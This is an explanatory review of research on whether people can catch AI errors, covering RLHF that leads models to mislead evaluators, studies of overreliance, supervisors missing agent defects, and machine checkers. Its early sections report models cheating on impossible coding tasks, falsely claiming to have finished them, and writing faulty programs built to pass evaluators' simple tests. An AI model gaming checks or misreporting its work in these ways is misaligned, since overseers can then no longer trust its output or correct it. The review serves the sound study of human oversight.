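Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to become harder for people to spot. They write about AI agents that do safety research, but much of the reasoning applies more widely. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. Models may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Eventually, an AI's arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

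Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They mention that Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These rates show that capable models still make serious errors, but they don't measure how often people miss them.

In the most direct experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or software imitating them, rate highly. Evaluators then had a few minutes to judge each answer. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved a larger share of their wrong answers. The share rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long stories and 18 points for computer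 programs.

In the programming experiment, evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and it made fewer of the common errors that people check for. If a model were similarly trained on the approval of people who had studied known failures, it might first stop making the errors they had learned to recognize and continue making the ones they had not.

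However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

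The follow-up researchers retrained a model in only one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat its tests with people. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, which had cut off about a third of its prompts. They still consider the underlying risk plausible but think the original study exaggerated its size.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. The experiment did not measure whether people caught fewer errors. It is reasonable to worry that approval training hides errors from people, but nobody has clearly shown how large the effect is.

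### Recognizing an error without knowing the answer

To tell wrong advice from right, a person needs evidence that differs between the two, such as her own answer, a test result or a known weakness of the system. If she has only the AI's confident explanation, and wrong answers come with explanations just as good, she can reject more advice overall but cannot get better at identifying which advice is wrong.

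Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put people in roughly this position. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one answer. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right, about what guessing would give. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

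Error-exposure training provides the same kind of feedback, so these results support using it to learn about a particular system. But the feedback ends when the trainee goes back to work. If a new version of the system fails in other ways and she can't judge its answers herself, she may have no way to find out.

Supervisors can also miss faults when they have the means to check for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty programs when an automatic check failed visibly, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

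*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistance helps people correct an AI. The study used GPT-5-mini and questions about facts, long texts, difficult science and deceptive AI behavior. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even if they had known every time the AI was wrong, they could have corrected only about three in ten of its errors.

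The researchers then took 122 items on which the AI was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| AI's main answer | People alone | People shown the top two answers | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points | 5.8 to 29.0 |
| Wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points | −2.2 to 12.7 |

The assistance clearly helped when the AI was right but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, even those who rejected its suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time. They may have suspected an error but been unable to find the correct answer.

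Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as overreliance, but their evidence that the two gains differ is weaker than it looks, because the difference is about 12 points with a margin of error of roughly 14. People also did slightly better with the wrong suggestions than alone, unlike the mammography readers, who found far fewer of the missed cancers when they used the software. However, these participants' scores had little room to fall, since they got fewer than one in five of those items right alone. They were also laypeople working with a single model, and none had trained on its failures. Specialists would probably recognize more errors in their own field.

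There is therefore solid evidence that laypeople facing hard questions cannot catch some errors without help. This is already true of radiologists to some extent, because readers working without AI missed 29% of the cancers that the mammography tool missed. How true it will be of them in the future depends on how far the software comes to surpass them.

### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

A more accurate system can leave fewer uncaught errors even if its users catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a chest X-ray tool makes 120 errors per 1,000 films and readers catch 60% of them, missing 48. If a new version makes 30 errors per 1,000 films and readers catch only 30% of them, they miss 21. In this example, any version with an error rate below 4.8% would leave fewer uncaught errors than the original, even if readers caught none of them.

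This reply is strong when the tool's job stays the same, but a hospital might use a more accurate tool on more patients, or let it clear normal films without a human reader. If the new version handled 2,000 films for every 1,000 the old one did, and nobody caught its errors, 60 errors would get through instead of 48. The average error might also do more harm, for example if the tool began to choose treatments.

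Greater reliance on automation can also leave people less able to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis in which more extensive automation improved routine performance but worsened people's performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A hospital would therefore need to compare total harm before and after an upgrade, including harm from rare failures, as well as accuracy.

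### A habit of checking

The habit of forming one's own judgment before seeing the software's output could remain useful after any list of known errors goes out of date. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants who searched the image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and made no more false alarms.

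Kunar changed the procedure instead of training a habit. That may be safer, since software can hide its marks until the reader has entered an opinion, whether or not she remembers her training. Letting participants choose whether to see the computer's marks was less useful, since few asked for them.

An independent search works only if people can do the task themselves. Otherwise, they need a way to check an answer that is easier than producing one. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. A programmer can test code she could not have written, and a doctor can biopsy a spot she cannot classify by eye. But nobody has an equally clear test of whether a body of research shows that a future AI will be safe. Training can teach people which checks to use for crisp tasks. For the hardest fuzzy tasks,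 trainers may not know the right answers to the practice cases.

Better displays do not necessarily solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

### Machine checkers

A second AI can review far more output than people can, without the boredom people feel when errors are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends such checkers partly because limited human oversight may not prevent rare failures. It also warns that cheap checkers will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they check. A checker trained on similar data may also miss the same problems as the first system.

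People may still contribute to oversight in certain areas. In Xu and colleagues' tests on deceptive AI assistants, people were better than the AI at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards someone's email address, but worse at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. It is hard to know whether to believe the person or the AI in a given case, because the AI's confidence on these tests did not predict whether it was right.

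The question of transfer applies to machine checkers as well as human trainees. In Arora and Liu's system, an AI agent called the "Onboarder" trains another agent by revising that agent's instructions, underlying model or supporting software. The Onboarder works from 20 practice cases and receives feedback on each attempt. The researchers then tested the trained agents on 180 new cases, 141 of which contained errors from 23 classes.

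They sorted these errors much as a study of human trainees would. Of the errors, 79 came from classes in the practice cases, 29 from classes with a close relative there (near transfer), and 33 from classes with none (far transfer). For example, confusing two patients with the same name is closely related to confusing two with the same name and date of birth, but a badly formed insurance number has no close relative in the practice cases.

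Arora and Liu could not draw a meaningful conclusion about transfer. Success varied widely between the three groups even for agents without this training, so some groups were probably harder than others. Three training runs with the same practice cases also produced agents with very different scores: 0.20, 0.32 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The untrained Gemini 3.5 Flash withheld 136 of the 141 defective forms, but it also withheld nearly all the valid ones, so the high rate is little evidence that it could tell them apart. A clearer test of transfer would repeat the training many times and vary which classes appeared in the practice cases, so that each class was sometimes a taught error and sometimes a new one. This would be expensive, since a single test of the untrained model on 200 cases cost about $190, but it would probably be easier than recruiting dozens of radiologists.

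### Training beside other safeguards

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Oversight can do this only if people can recognize some of the errors the safeguards miss. Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. They recommend standards for what users must understand, and policies that organizations revise as the technology changes.

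Training on known failures is still worthwhile for common errors that a reader can confirm by eye, as long as someone updates the cases. It can also teach her to use other safeguards by recording her own reading first, ordering an independent test when she can't judge an answer, and reporting a change in patients or equipment. Monitoring then has to detect changes in error rates too small for one person to notice, and independent verification has to catch errors that look correct even to a well-trained reader.

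*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build AI agents to choose their own steps in many different situations, so nobody can list every failure in advance. If staff can neither recognize a harmful error nor test for it in time, the remaining safeguard is to limit what the system may do, for example by blocking irreversible actions.

A hospital can use reliance drills to decide how much weight to give its staff's review. If trained readers catch most planted errors of a certain kind and still accept correct advice, their review offers some protection against that kind of error. If they miss most of those errors, the hospital should not give the AI more freedom on the grounds that a trained person checks its work.
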